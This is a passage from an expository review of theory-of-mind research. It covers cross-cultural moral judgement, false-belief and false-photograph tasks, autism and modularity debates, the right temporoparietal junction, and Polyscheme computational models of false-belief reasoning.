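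The wider account is harder to test, because it can explain opposite results. Kupfer and colleagues say that people pay less attention to innocent intentions when the harm is severe, because preventing it matters more. They also say that the law is more likely to require a guilty mind when the penalty is severe, because a wrongful conviction would do the accused so much harm. A killing involves both a severe harm and a severe penalty, so the account would fit whether people ignored the killer's intentions or studied them closely. Similarly, people can gain reputation by condemning quickly or by inquiring carefully, depending on the audience. Where the account makes a clear prediction about severity, the results from the ten societies don't support it. People judged poisoning more severely than any other offence, but intention affected their judgements of it more than it did for the average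 offence.

The effort of inferring intentions also can't explain much of what happens in these experiments, because participants learn the intentions with almost no effort and still differ in how much they let them count. To test the first step of the account, researchers could withhold this information and let participants spend time or money to get it. Participants should then seek less of it when it takes more time or money to get, and more of it when they will have to choose whether to work with the wrongdoer. If neither factor made any difference, that would be evidence against the account.

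### Whether the variation counts against necessity

Barrett and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that people everywhere consider an agent's reasons in most moral judgements, from a weak one, that such reasons play some part in every society. Their results contradict the strong hypothesis and support the weak one. Neither hypothesis is quite the same as the claim that moral judgement needs mindreading, since people can know that the man thought the insecticide was safe and still condemn him. Barrett and Saxe suggest that where water is scarce, people may think it reckless to put anything into a shared supply. They would then be holding the man to a strict duty of care, even if they knew exactly what he believed.

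So the harsh verdicts don't refute the claim that moral judgement requires mindreading. But the excuses that every society accepted are weaker evidence for mindreading than they look. Barrett and Saxe take the leniency about self-defence as a sign that no society disregards mental states altogether. Yet an onlooker can see the attacker, or the fire that the man needs to put out. In both cases the man's beliefs are true, so a judge who considered only the facts would excuse him too. A mistaken belief about a fight would excuse him only if the judge considered what he believed, and in Yasawa it made no difference.

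The failed attempts in the later study provide better evidence. Yasawans rated them about 0.6 of a point worse than acts with the same harmless outcome and no bad intention. The two differ only in the agent's state of mind, so people condemned someone for what he had meant to do, even in a society that discourages talk about minds. The study of ten societies included no failed attempts, so it can't show whether the Himba would do the same.

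## The false photograph test and the idea of a specialised system

Even the Yasawans, who avoid discussing other people's thoughts, took some account of what a wrongdoer had meant to do. People might do this with an ability that deals only with minds, or with the same reasoning that tells them where a ball will roll. Researchers usually ask whether mindreading is domain-specific, but they use that term in three ways. It can mean that mindreading relies on special knowledge, such as knowing that people form beliefs from what they see; on a special mechanism, which runs only when someone thinks about minds; or on a brain area that does nothing else.

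A person can have specialised knowledge or a specialised brain area without having been born with a mechanism for the task. Chess masters know a great deal that applies only to chess, but nobody thinks they were born with a chess mechanism. Practised readers have a patch of visual cortex that responds strongly to written words, although writing is too recent for that patch to have evolved for reading.

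### A camera in place of a person

A child might fail the Maxi task for reasons unrelated to minds. Saxe (2008), in *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, gives the example of poor impulse control, which would make it hard for a child not to point to the object's real location. To check this, researchers need a task that is just as hard but doesn't involve a mind, and Deborah Zaitchik published one in 1990.

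In one of her puppet shows, Bert takes Rubber Duckie out of the bathtub, puts it on the bed and photographs it with a Polaroid camera. Ernie then puts the duck back in the bathtub. The experimenter holds up the photograph with its back to the child and asks, "In the picture, where is Rubber Duckie?"

The steps match those of the Maxi story. Maxi sees the chocolate in the cupboard, and the camera records the duck on the bed. Somebody then moves the object, and the child has to answer based on where it was before, despite knowing that it has moved. If three-year-olds fail the Maxi task only because they don't understand minds, they should have no trouble with the photograph task.

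Children had at least as much trouble with the false photograph test as with the false belief test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in three of Zaitchik's experiments, where guessing would give 50%.

| | Beliefs | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds, first experiment | 54% | 46% |
| Four-year-olds, first experiment | 89% | 67% |
| Five-year-olds, first experiment | not tested | 82% |
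| Four-year-olds, with reminders of where the object was and is | 94% | 72% |
| Three-year-olds, also asked before the change | 30% | 19% |
| Four-year-olds, also asked before the change | 80% | 55% |

Poor memory doesn't explain children's failures on the photograph test. In the experiment with reminders, 26 of the 27 children could say where the object had been when the puppet took the picture, yet many still gave the wrong answer about the picture.

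Zaitchik also built a machine that makes no pictures, a sloping tube with a rod across it. The child put in a toy and removed the rod, so the toy slid into a hidden trap. With the rod back in place, a second toy stayed at the top. Three-year-olds gave the toys' locations correctly 70% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. So they could follow a machine that affected one object and not another, as long as the result wasn't a representation.

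Zaitchik concluded that small children have difficulty with beliefs because beliefs are representations, not because they are mental. She suggested that children first assume that both beliefs and photographs match reality, then discover the exceptions separately for each. They would learn about beliefs sooner because they constantly predict people's behaviour and face consequences when they are wrong. On this account, children acquire special knowledge about minds but do not need a special mechanism to acquire it.

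However, when psychologists later gave three- and four-year-olds closely matched versions of the false belief and false photograph tasks, the two were equally hard on average, but children who passed one were not much more likely to pass the other. Drawing attention to the back of the photograph helped with the photograph task, while drawing attention to the mistaken person did not help with the belief task. Children may have struggled with the photograph task because they were unsure whether the question was about the scene in the picture or the scene in front of them. If so, the two tasks are hard for different reasons, and the early failures are weak evidence of a shared difficulty with representations.

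### Autistic children and Leslie's module

The photograph task became important in the debate about modules because of how autistic children performed on it. Leslie and Thaiss (1992) found that autistic children did very poorly on tests about beliefs but scored at or near the top of the scale on comparable tests about pictures. According to a Macmillan textbook figure based on the same data, typically developing four-year-olds did better on the belief tests than on the picture tests.

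Leekam and Perner (1991), in *Does the autistic-child have a metarepresentational deficit*, also found that autistic children passed Zaitchik's photograph task and failed a false-belief task. *Understanding photos, models, and beliefs* extended the comparison to tasks where a child uses a photograph or a scale model of a room to find a toy in the real room. Autistic children could do these too, but did worse on false-belief tasks.

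In *Pretending and believing*, Leslie (1994) infers from this pattern that autistic children lack something only the belief task requires, which he thinks is the Theory-of-Mind Mechanism. Both tasks require the child to recall an earlier scene and resist answering from the present one, and autistic children can evidently do that, since they pass with photographs. A separate, general process, the selection processor, suppresses the obvious answer and finds the right one. It is still immature in typical three-year-olds, so they fail both tasks. Autistic children have a good enough selection processor but an impaired Theory-of-Mind Mechanism, so they fail only the belief task.

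If Leslie is right, three-year-olds should show some understanding of false belief when a task places fewer demands on general processing. He and Luca Surian told three-year-olds a story about Sally, who leaves three sharp pencils and one broken one in a room. While she is away, Ann sharpens the broken pencil and breaks the others. Sally then calls for her favourite pencil and adds that it's broken. Three pencils now fit that description, which should prompt a child to wonder which one Sally has in mind. She must mean the one Ann sharpened, and 48% of the children chose it. Only about 20% chose it when Sally had stayed and watched. Some children were apparently taking account of what Sally had seen, but about half still chose the wrong pencil when she had been away.

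Leslie also relies on pretend play. Children begin to pretend between 18 and 24 months, and at about the same time they understand other people's pretence, such as when a mother talks into a banana. He thinks one mechanism makes both possible, because the child has to represent the mother as pretending that the banana is a telephone. In one of his experiments, the experimenter encouraged each of ten children, aged 26 to 36 months, to pretend to fill two toy cups, and then turned one cup upside down. All ten correctly picked out the "full" cup and the "empty" one, so they certainly followed the game. However, a child could follow a game of pretence by thinking of the mother as acting as if the banana were a telephone, without attributing any mental attitude to her. Leslie answers that one could explain away an understanding of false belief in the same way. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't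 show that either ability needs a module.

The difference in children's performance on the photograph and belief tasks is better evidence for specialised knowledge than for a specialised mechanism. Autistic children in these studies were usually older than the preschoolers, so they had had more time to learn about photographs. If they had also paid less attention to people, or had fewer conversations about what people think, they might have learned less about minds. Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal reported in 1998 that deaf children of hearing parents also did better with photographs than with beliefs. These children often have little early conversation because their families don't sign fluently, and there is no reason to think they were born without a mindreading module.

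Gernsbacher and Yergeau dispute the long-standing claim that poor performance on such tasks is unique to autistic people. Baron-Cohen had argued for a module, but later thought that a fully innate module and a purely general learning mechanism might both be untenable, and proposed an intermediate "minimalist innate modularity" (Baron-Cohen, 1999).

### Out-of-date photographs and misleading signs

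Leslie's inference also depends on how well the two tasks match. The photograph of the duck on the bed accurately records where the duck was, and nobody takes it to show where she is now. Maxi's belief is about where the chocolate is now, and it is wrong. Leslie describes the photograph as out of date, and points out that it would involve falsehood only if somebody took it for a picture of the present. The photograph task therefore lacks what makes the Maxi task hard, which is two conflicting claims about the same moment.

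A misleading sign is a closer match to a false belief than a photograph is. Suppose an arrow at a crossroads points left to an ice-cream van, and the van moves to the right-hand road but nobody turns the arrow. Although the arrow has no mind, it now gives the wrong location for the van, just as Maxi's belief gives the wrong location for the chocolate.

Susan Leekam, Josef Perner and colleagues reported in 2008 that preschoolers who did well with such signs tended to do well with false beliefs, even after the researchers had allowed for their scores on photographs. In 2014, Lai-Sang Iao and Leekam reported that autistic children had about as much difficulty with signs as with beliefs. There is also evidence that the original photograph task was too easy because it required less impulse control than the false-belief task. Autistic children did badly on a new version whose demands on impulse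 control were closer to those of the false-belief task.

These results weaken the case for a special mechanism considerably, because Leslie's argument depends on autistic children failing only at tasks about minds. His defenders could answer that understanding signs also involves thinking about minds. People put up signs to tell others something, and a child might work out where the arrow points people by imagining what a passer-by would believe. If so, trouble with minds would cause trouble with signs. But this answer makes it much harder to find any test that could show the mechanism to be limited to minds. Impulse control doesn't explain everything either. Better-matched tasks show only that general demands can produce failure, and autistic children may fail the belief task for more than one reason.

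### Two systems or many

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems for keeping track of beliefs. They wanted to explain how infants seem to anticipate a mistaken person's actions even though three-year-olds can't answer questions about Maxi. They also wanted to explain how adults follow one another's thoughts at the speed of conversation even though reasoning carefully about beliefs takes effort. On their account, one system is fast and makes few demands on attention, but can handle only a narrow range of cases. The other develops later and is flexible, but slow and demanding. They compare this with number, where infants and many animals have a quick but limited sense of quantity, and people later learn exact arithmetic.

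The fast system records where an agent last encountered an object and predicts that the agent will act as though the object were still there, without representing beliefs as such. This is enough to predict that Maxi will look for the chocolate in the cupboard, where he last encountered it, but not to handle a mistake about what something is. Suppose Maxi has seen his father go into the garage and does not know that his father is the man who plays Father Christmas. He will look in the garage for his father but not for Father Christmas, and a record that links Maxi, one man and one place can't capture the difference.

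This limit matters for the moral cases because Grace knows where the powder is but is mistaken about what it is. On Apperly and Butterfill's account, people must therefore use the slow, demanding system to excuse her.

In 2013, Jason Low and Joseph Watts reported some support for the account. Adults and children looked in the right direction when an agent was mistaken about where an object was, but not when the agent was mistaken about what it was, even though the adults could answer a direct question about this. The evidence that a fast system for minds exists is less secure. The large recent study of toddlers did not find the looking behaviour the system should produce. Adults are slower to say how many dots they can see on a wall when a figure on the screen sees a different number, which looks like rapid and involuntary mindreading. But in 2014, Idalmis Santiesteban, Cecilia Heyes and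 colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow and found a similar delay, so the figure may simply direct people's attention to one side of the wall, as an arrow does.

Wayne Christensen and John Michael argued in 2016 that mindreading relies on more than two cooperating systems. They doubt that fast processes are always rigid and flexible ones always slow, as a division into two systems suggests. A cloakroom attendant who sees a guest hesitate between two similar coats may realise at once that she can't tell which is hers. He could do this by combining what he notices about her gaze, his memory of where the coats have been, his knowledge of how such evenings usually go and ordinary causal reasoning. Following gaze may be a specialised process, but memory and causal reasoning are not.

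This seems a more realistic picture of a cloakroom, but it is harder to test because a theory with many cooperating systems is compatible with most patterns of speed and error. The two-systems account is easier to test because it predicts that practice will not teach people to anticipate mistakes about identity as quickly as mistakes about location. If practice did, the fast system would not have the fixed limit that Apperly and Butterfill claim. Neither account shows that there is a mechanism that works only on minds, and at least one computer model passes the false-belief test using general-purpose parts.

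### The right temporoparietal junction

Researchers have used brain scans to study a separate question, whether any brain tissue is reserved for thinking about minds. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, adapted Zaitchik's contrast for adults. In one false-belief story, John tells Emily that he owns a Porsche. His car is a Ford, but Emily knows nothing about cars and believes him. In a false-photograph story, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple to the ground while the film is developing. Participants read each story in a scanner and chose a word to complete a sentence about it.

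The temporoparietal junction, on both the right (RTPJ) and the left, responded more to the belief stories than to the photograph stories. Participants took slightly longer to answer the photograph questions (2.8 seconds compared with 2.6), so the stronger response to belief stories was probably not due to difficulty. The region was no more active during descriptions of a person's height or clothing than during descriptions of objects such as planets, so it was not simply responding to people. It was more active when a story described what someone wanted, for example that Susie's parents hoped to hold her birthday party outside.

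The contrast has proved very reliable. Saxe says that from around 2000 every laboratory that looked for the brain regions involved in mindreading found basically the same ones. Koster-Hale and Saxe show the average result for 63 people who read stories about beliefs and photographs, with activity in both temporoparietal junctions and in regions along the middle of the brain. The RTPJ also responds more to false beliefs than to closely matched stories about misleading maps or signs, so the effect doesn't depend on the photographs being out of date.

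But the region also responded to stories that were not about beliefs. The fairest measure of its response comes from seven people in whom Saxe and Kanwisher had located the region in a separate experiment. Its signal rose by an average of 1.6% during belief stories and 0.7% during photograph stories. The difference is large, but the photograph stories still produced nearly half as much response as the belief stories.

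The more serious challenge came from research on attention. In a typical experiment, a cue suggests where a target will appear on a screen. When the target appears somewhere else, people have to redirect their attention, and this too activates the RTPJ. In 2008, Mitchell's *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind* reported that the area he had located with belief stories also responded when a cue misled people, though the task did not require thinking about anybody's thoughts. The region's actual function might therefore be to switch from one source of information to another, for instance from where the chocolate is to where Maxi thinks it is. In a footnote, Saxe and Kanwisher had already suggested a version of this idea, in which other people's mental states might be one kind of relevant event that the region detects.

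Higher-resolution scans later partly separated the two responses. The peaks for beliefs and for redirecting attention were 6 to 10 millimetres apart, and the displacement was in the same direction when researchers compared the two tasks in the same people. Ordinary scans could easily have blurred two neighbouring areas into one. The finer scans are therefore evidence against Mitchell's claim that the two tasks use the same region. But the areas could still overlap, and the scans don't show that any part of the region is used only for thinking about minds.

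The distance also matters for the experiment in which stimulating the RTPJ changed people's judgements of attempted harm. A magnetic coil disturbs an area a centimetre or more across, so it could well have affected both responses. The shift in moral judgement may have come partly from disrupted attention.

Scans can't show whether a person needs the tissue only for beliefs, but an injury could, at least in principle, if damage to the tissue removed the ability to reason about beliefs and left reasoning about photographs intact. Apperly and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2007 in eleven people with brain damage, using tasks designed to match more closely than the originals. Those who had trouble with false beliefs also had trouble with false photographs, including some who did well on other tasks that were about equally demanding. Eleven people with varied injuries can't settle the matter,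 and a small enough injury in the right place might still impair one kind of reasoning and not the other. So far, there is good evidence that the tissue responds preferentially to thoughts about minds, and much weaker evidence that it is dedicated to them.

### Mindreading as something people teach

Specialised brain tissue would not show that mindreading is innate, since reading print also comes to rely on specialised tissue and has to be learned. In 2014 Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith argued that children learn to read minds from other people, much as they learn to read print. For example, a father tells his daughter that her brother is crying because he thinks she has lost his bear. Over years of such remarks, she learns which mental states there are, what causes them and what people do as a result. Heyes accepts that babies inherit some helpful tendencies, such as an interest in faces,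 but thinks that the concepts and much of the skill come from the culture. The child may end up with special knowledge of minds, a practised routine that she uses only for them and a brain region that responds to them, without having been born with any of these.

Some of the best evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children created a new sign language after schools brought them together in the late 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that the first generation of signers, by then adults, had few signs for mental states and did worse on a false-belief task than younger people who had learned a richer version of the language. Decades of ordinary social life had apparently not been enough for the older group to do well on the task. When retested about two years later, they had learned more of these signs and did better. However, the groups were very small, and the new vocabulary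 may have helped people to express or apply an understanding they already had.

Heyes's view also implies that children should learn mindreading more slowly where adults avoid talking about thoughts. Samoa is another society with a doctrine of opacity of mind, and in 2013 Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble reported that most Samoan children did not pass a false-belief task until about age eight. This roughly fits Heyes's view, but a child who has learned that it is rude to guess at people's thoughts may know where Maxi will look and still prefer to say where the chocolate is.

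## A model that passes the false-belief test with general-purpose parts

If children learn mindreading from other people, as Heyes holds, they must start with machinery that can learn it, and that machinery might not be specific to minds. One way to test whether general machinery could be enough is to give the false-belief task to a program built from general-purpose parts. *Attention and Association Explain the Emergence of Reasoning About False Beliefs* (Bello, Bignoli and Cassimatis, 2007) describes such a program.

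The model is based on the cognitive substrate hypothesis, which holds that a fairly small set of domain-general mechanisms, properly combined, can explain much, and perhaps all, of higher cognition. The argument for it comes from evolution. People sail yachts and make microprocessors, which their distant ancestors never had to do, so they presumably use abilities that evolved for other purposes. Those ancestors did have to cope with physical objects, so the researchers' list of basic abilities covers time, space, paths, parts and wholes, events, identity, causes, simple goals and alternative situations, but does not include beliefs.

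This argument is weaker for mindreading than for yachts. Our ancestors lived in groups for millions of years, so natural selection had plenty of time to produce a mechanism for understanding other people. The hypothesis therefore needs support from a working model.

### Specialists, worlds and a single focus

The program runs on Polyscheme, a cognitive architecture that Nicholas Cassimatis designed. A cognitive architecture is a computational account of the fixed mechanisms that produce all of a mind's abilities. Polyscheme's mechanisms are called specialists. One reasons about time, another about categories, another about whether two things are really the same thing, and each stores information in whatever form suits its subject. But all of them can perform the same few operations. They can draw a conclusion from given facts, set a subgoal, look for objects that might be identical, and work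 out what would be true in an imagined situation.

The specialists coordinate through a single focus of attention, so at any moment they all work on the same proposition. Polyscheme collects their assessments of whether it is true, combines them and sends the result back to every specialist. The designers cite the Stroop effect as a reason for building it this way. People are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green, which suggests that reading and colour recognition run at the same time and need something to bring them together.

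A typical proposition is `Location(cookie, jar A, t1, R)`, where t1 is a time and R is the real world, as far as the program has information about it. Any other letter in place of R stands for a past, future, hypothetical or counterfactual situation. An E in place of t1 means the proposition holds at all times.

Each proposition also has two ratings, one for the evidence in its favour and one for the evidence against it. The possible ratings are "certainly", "very likely", "likely", "maybe" and "unknown". If there is a little evidence that John likes Mary and a little that he doesn't, both ratings are "maybe". If someone then finds a note in which John says he likes her, the rating in favour rises to "certainly" and the one against becomes "unknown".

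Before anyone applied Polyscheme to beliefs, researchers had used it to model how people reason about physical objects and work out the grammar of English sentences. These tasks have little in common on the surface, and the hypothesis requires that kind of range.

### Sue and the cookie

In the program's version of the Maxi story, Sue sees a cookie in jar A and goes outside. While she is away, the cookie is moved to jar B. The program has to identify where Sue thinks the cookie is.

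Apart from the events of the story, the program has five rules. An agent who has a line of sight to an object knows where it is. An object can't be in two places at once, and it will most probably stay where it is. A line of sight will most likely last from one moment to the next. An agent who wants an object and knows where it is will reach for it there.

The program then proceeds as follows.

1. It classifies Sue as an agent. This immediately creates an imagined world, w, containing the proposition `Same(self, Sue, E, w)`. In that world, the program and Sue are the same individual.
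2. World w inherits what the program has recorded about the real world, but with slightly weaker ratings. The cookie is in jar A in both worlds.
3. Sue goes outside, and the program registers the cookie's move to jar B. The proposition about the cookie's location has no entry for who knows about it, so the new location carries over into w as well. If the program answered at this point, it would say jar B, as a typical three-year-old does.
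4. A specialist that looks for conflicts finds one. In w, the program and Sue are supposed to be identical, but the program has a line of sight to the cookie in jar B and Sue does not.
5. The program shifts its focus to Sue's line of sight. She last had one to the cookie when it was in jar A, and objects tend to stay where they are. So in w the cookie is in jar A.

If Sue wants the cookie, the rule about reaching now predicts that she will try jar A. Bello and colleagues say their approach is closest to simulation theory, because the program reasons as if it were Sue. However, it also needs explicit rules to set up and guide the simulation. They think pure simulation theory has trouble without such rules, since a child who merely imagines being Maxi has no way of knowing which of her own beliefs to set aside.

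They also claim that three-year-olds already have all five rules, and that younger children fail only because they haven't yet learned to take the last step.

A year earlier, *Developmental Accounts of Theory-of-Mind Acquisition* (Bello and Cassimatis, 2006) had used the same architecture to explain the same change differently. In that model, four-year-olds connect an imagined world to a person's mind and predict her actions from where things are in that world. Three-year-olds make the prediction without an imagined world, using a simpler rule that combines where the object really is with what the person has seen.

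The simpler rule is enough to pass some tests that look like tests of belief. Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman told children about Susan, who has seen a marker pen on the kitchen table but not the one on a shelf in the living room. Children can work out that she will go to the table just by remembering what she saw. Bello and Cassimatis point out that success on this test doesn't show that a child can think about false beliefs.

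The rule does less well with the moved cookie. As written, it selects a place that holds the object now and that the person has seen. Sue never saw the cookie in jar B, so the rule predicts a search there only if having seen the jar itself is enough. Otherwise it makes no prediction, whereas three-year-olds usually say she will look in the new place.

The two models also differ on what children lack. In the earlier one, children have to acquire one rule, change another and start applying imagined worlds to minds, while in the later one they have to redirect their attention. Both models pass the test, so we can't use their success to determine which account of children is right, or whether either is. It shows only that general mechanisms can produce the correct answer.

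### Learning from wrong predictions

In the later model, the program learns to refocus by making mistakes. An associative learner, which records things that occur together, notes which propositions are true whenever the program acts or predicts somebody else's action. Suppose the program predicts several times that people will look where an object really is, but they look somewhere else, and each time its line of sight differs from theirs. The program gradually builds a ranked list of the kinds of proposition that accompany failed predictions, with those about line of sight near the top. When the specialist that resolves conflicts finds a proposition of a listed kind that names another agent, it makes that proposition the focus.

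Bello and colleagues suspect that children take so long because they get few useful examples. The people whose actions a child predicts are usually in the same room and can see the same things. Infants often follow an adult's gaze to an object, but the researchers doubt that this helps much with predicting what the adult will do.

Noah Goodman and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation in 2006, with a probabilistic model. Their simulated child starts with a simple theory, that everybody knows whatever is the case, and a more complex one, that people know only what they have had a chance to see. The child prefers the simpler theory until enough surprises count against it. Bello and colleagues object that very young children already understand that what people can see affects what they know, so they can't be discovering it at four. Their own model avoids this objection because children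 in it can have this knowledge but neglect it. But both models attribute the change to surprises that build up over time, so it would be hard to tell them apart from the ages at which children pass.

The Nicaraguan signers may be a problem for both models. The older signers had decades to learn from failed predictions, yet their answers improved when they learned more signs for mental states. Language plays no part in the learning in either model, so neither explains why new signs came with better answers.

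### The override rule

The 2007 paper describes the change of focus mostly in words. Bello and Guarini later gave a more general rule for dealing with differences between oneself and another person. Let H(x) mean that a proposition P holds for x at a given time in an imagined world w. In simplified form, the rule is:

`H(self) ∧ ¬H(other) ∧ (self = other) → ¬H(self)`

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies". In words, suppose that in world w something holds for me at a certain time but not for the other person, and that I am the other person. Then it does not hold for me in w either. If P is "the cookie is in jar B", the rule removes P from the world in which the program is Sue.

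The rule's conclusion denies one of its own premises, but Polyscheme avoids a contradiction by lowering every inherited certainty to "very likely" when it detects that a world is contrary to fact. If P had entered w as a certainty, the program would have had to treat P as both certainly true and certainly false of the same individual at the same time. Because evidence can overturn a proposition that is only very likely, the program can apply the override and continue reasoning. In the real world, the cookie is still certainly in jar B.

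Introspection, meaning considering what one currently believes, uses the same machinery without the override. The program imagines a world in which it is identical to itself, `Same(self, self, E, A)`. The rule can't apply there, because P would have to both hold and not hold for the program. Since nothing in this world conflicts with reality, each belief keeps its full rating. Bello and Guarini think this explains why people find it easier to say what they believe than what others believe, and why they feel more certain about it.

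An earlier self is more like another person. A child who opens a sweet tube and finds pencils has to override that knowledge to report what she thought was inside before she opened it. The account therefore predicts that children who struggle with other people's false beliefs will also struggle with their own past ones, and Wellman and his co-authors found this across many studies. The finding doesn't favour this account over theory theory, which makes the same prediction because a child who doesn't understand that beliefs can be false should fail in both cases.

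The override rule also depends on other parts of the program, which must first establish that P does not hold for Sue. In the cookie story, the rules about lines of sight do that. People learn what others believe from many other sources, such as what they say, what they have read and how surprised they look, and each source would need its own rules.

### Another person's belief and one's own reactions

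If the program treats Sue's beliefs as ordinary propositions in another world, those beliefs might affect the program's own actions as well as its predictions of hers. In 2010, Ágnes Kovács, Ernő Téglás and Ansgar Endress published an experiment that seemed to show a similar effect in people.

*Shared Representations of Belief and Their Effects on Action Selection* (Bello, 2011) describes an experiment in which adults watched a ball roll behind a screen while an onlooker was present. The ball then either stayed there or rolled out of view. The onlooker left, and in some scenes the ball moved again while the onlooker was away, so the onlooker came back with a false belief. Finally the screen came down, and participants pressed a key as soon as they detected the ball, a task that gave them no reason to think about the onlooker.

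Participants were slowest when neither they nor the onlooker had reason to expect the ball behind the screen. They were about equally fast in the other cases, including the one in which only the onlooker expected it there. The results were similar when a pile of boxes appeared at the end instead of the returning onlooker. When the boxes replaced the onlooker throughout, only the participants' own expectations affected their speed. Kovács and her colleagues concluded that people automatically track what others believe and store those beliefs in the same form as their own. They reported a comparable pattern in how long seven-month-old infants looked at the scenes.

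To reproduce this, Bello gave the program a key-pressing rule that does not specify a world. The program presses early if the ball is behind the screen in either its own world or the onlooker's. Otherwise, it waits until the screen is fully down. It also spends extra time considering whether the ball might be in some unknown place. Bello measured this time in processing cycles and gives the counts for two of the experiments.

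| Who expects the ball behind the screen? | Boxes replace the onlooker at the end | Boxes throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Participant and onlooker | 305 | 343 |
| Neither | 330 | 419 |
| Onlooker only | 300 | 343 |
| Participant only | 310 | 419 |

The right-hand column must contain an error. With no onlooker in the scene, the program should be fast when the participant expects the ball and slow otherwise, and Bello says it was. The figures in the last two rows were probably swapped. He also says the counts in this column are lower than in the other experiments, but they are higher than those in the column beside it.

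Bello says he was not trying to fit the human data precisely, but he reports correlations between the program's cycle counts and rough estimates of people's reaction times. They were 0.94 for the original experiment, 0.69 for the one in which boxes appeared at the end, and 0.97 for the one with boxes throughout. Each is based on only four points. His p-values match a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would double them to about 0.06, 0.31 and 0.03. So the program reproduces the general pattern, but the statistics add little to what one can see from the averages.

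The program also behaves oddly when only the onlooker expects the ball. It presses the key before the screen is down, because of a belief that it has recorded as false. A person who did this would presumably keep pressing the key when there was no ball. Human participants could instead have waited to see the ball and recognised it a little faster.

Bello calls it unsettling that other people's false beliefs might influence our actions. He grants that this would often be a disadvantage, but suggests it could help in conversation. After we tell people something, we normally speak as if they now believe it, and having those presumed beliefs directly available may save effort when we choose what to say next.

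The finding may not need an explanation of this kind. In 2015, Jonathan Phillips and colleagues reported 13 experiments on the adult version of the task. They obtained the original pattern of reaction times but traced it to an attention check, which required participants to press a key during the scene. The timing of the check differed between conditions, and this produced the apparent effect of the onlooker's belief. If that is right, a program that reacts to the onlooker's belief reproduces an accident of the experiment, and its unrestricted rule for action is a defect. The infants pressed no keys, so this criticism doesn't apply to them directly. *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* (Low, Apperly and colleagues, 2016) describes adults' reasoning about beliefs as only sometimes automatic, which also leaves little reason to build automatic tracking into every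 encounter.

The 2011 model is hard to reconcile with the 2007 one. Bello argues that general mechanisms already present in infancy are enough to explain the results, so researchers should hesitate before crediting infants with a module for mindreading. But his program has ready-made rules that detect when the onlooker has missed an event and keep that event out of the onlooker's world. Three-year-olds supposedly haven't learned to notice such differences and act on them. Perhaps infants can do this when they only have to watch, and lose the ability when they have to answer a question, but the models don't explain why.

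### How general the parts are

Bello and colleagues' best argument for a general ability is that inheritance saves storage. A person who knows a thousand facts about the world can expect almost any stranger to believe most of them, such as that rain is wet. A program that kept a separate list of beliefs for every person would have to copy these facts for each one, then again for what Sue thinks Maxi believes, and again for what Maxi thinks Sue thinks. With inheritance, Sue's world needs to contain only the beliefs that differ from the program's own. To find out whether Sue believes that rain is wet, the program checks her world, finds no entry about rain, and uses the entry in its own.

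The researchers direct this argument partly at theory theory, which they say would require people to learn a new theory for everyone they meet. That seems unfair, because a theory can contain a general law about anyone who wants something and believes she can get it, just as the program's rules apply to any agent. The argument works better against storing people's beliefs one by one than against having a theory about belief.

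Inheritance also has a drawback. The program assumes that other people know everything it has on record unless it detects a reason not to. If it failed to register that the boy who throws away a bag with a cupcake in it had not seen the cupcake, it would conclude that he threw the cupcake away knowingly. Children who fail false-belief tasks tend to make a similar mistake, judging that he meant to do something bad. A mechanism like this would therefore explain some harsh verdicts on accidents as failures to set aside one's own knowledge, but not the verdicts of people who know about the agent's mistake and still condemn him.

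Imagined worlds have other uses. A planner needs them to compare taking the bus with walking. In pretend play, a child treats a banana as a telephone while still knowing that it is a banana, which requires much the same handling of identity as treating oneself as Sue. Leslie took the early appearance of pretence as a sign of a special mechanism for minds, whereas Bello and colleagues treat pretence as one more use of a general mechanism. Both views are compatible with the observation that children pretend before they are two, and both need an explanation of why success with false beliefs takes about two more years.

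To extend Polyscheme from reasoning about physical objects to reasoning about minds, however, the researchers had to add three things. One tracks lines of sight, one detects agents, and one makes exceptions to the principle that identical things share all their properties. They doubt that these really count as additions, because each could be useful elsewhere. Detecting agents might help track moving objects, for example, and pretence also needs exceptions to the principle about identity. They give no such example for lines of sight, but the same geometry could show which corners of a room a lamp will light.

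This defence is reasonable for the mechanisms, but it doesn't cover all the knowledge the program needs. One of its five rules connects seeing with knowing, and another connects wanting and knowing with reaching. Both rules are only about minds. The conflict resolver's preference for propositions that name another agent would also be strange outside perspective-taking. Bello and Cassimatis acknowledged this in the earlier paper, where they counted one rule about how perception affects a person's mental state, and one about how that state leads to action, as the small "theory" that remained. The program is therefore good evidence that mindreading can run on general mechanisms, but it still uses special knowledge about minds.

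The program is also a mindreader, at least in the sense that matters for moral judgement. Bello and Cassimatis say that a child can pass the test without explicitly representing beliefs, because the child represents a cookie in a different jar and not a belief about a cookie. But the program connects that situation to Sue in particular and uses it to predict what she will do, which amounts to attributing a belief to her, whatever the format. Leslie's mechanism also represents the person's attitude, but this format has no place for it. A world can record that for Sue the banana is a telephone, but on its own it doesn't show whether she believes this or is only pretending, which someone deciding whether to blame her would often need to know.

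Another weakness is that the 2007 paper reports no quantitative fit to children's data. Hiatt and Trafton say in *A Cognitive Model of Theory of Mind* that they prefer models that have one. Their program uses ACT-R, another general-purpose architecture that is older and more widely used. It processes a simulated play, records who saw each event, and receives a reward or a punishment for its answers. At first the object's true location is the easiest to retrieve, so the program gives that as its answer. As it develops, it learns to check whether the character knew about that location and, if not, to choose one that she did know about. Hiatt and Trafton think that learning alone doesn't account for the change, so they also build in a capacity to select between competing beliefs and have it mature with age.

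Bello and colleagues aim to match the curve that Wellman and his co-authors found. On that curve, the odds of a correct answer are even at 44 months and are multiplied by 2.94 with each further year, which gives about 33% correct at age three, 59% at four and 81% at five. To produce a curve like this, they would have to specify how often a child meets people with false beliefs and how many failed predictions it takes to change her focus. Without those numbers, the model is compatible with success at almost any age.

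Defenders of Polyscheme can fairly reply that a close fit to one experiment is a poor measure of a general theory of cognition, and that a model deserves credit for handling many situations with few mechanisms. But the model also includes a specific claim about what changes between the ages of three and four, and testing that claim requires data from children.

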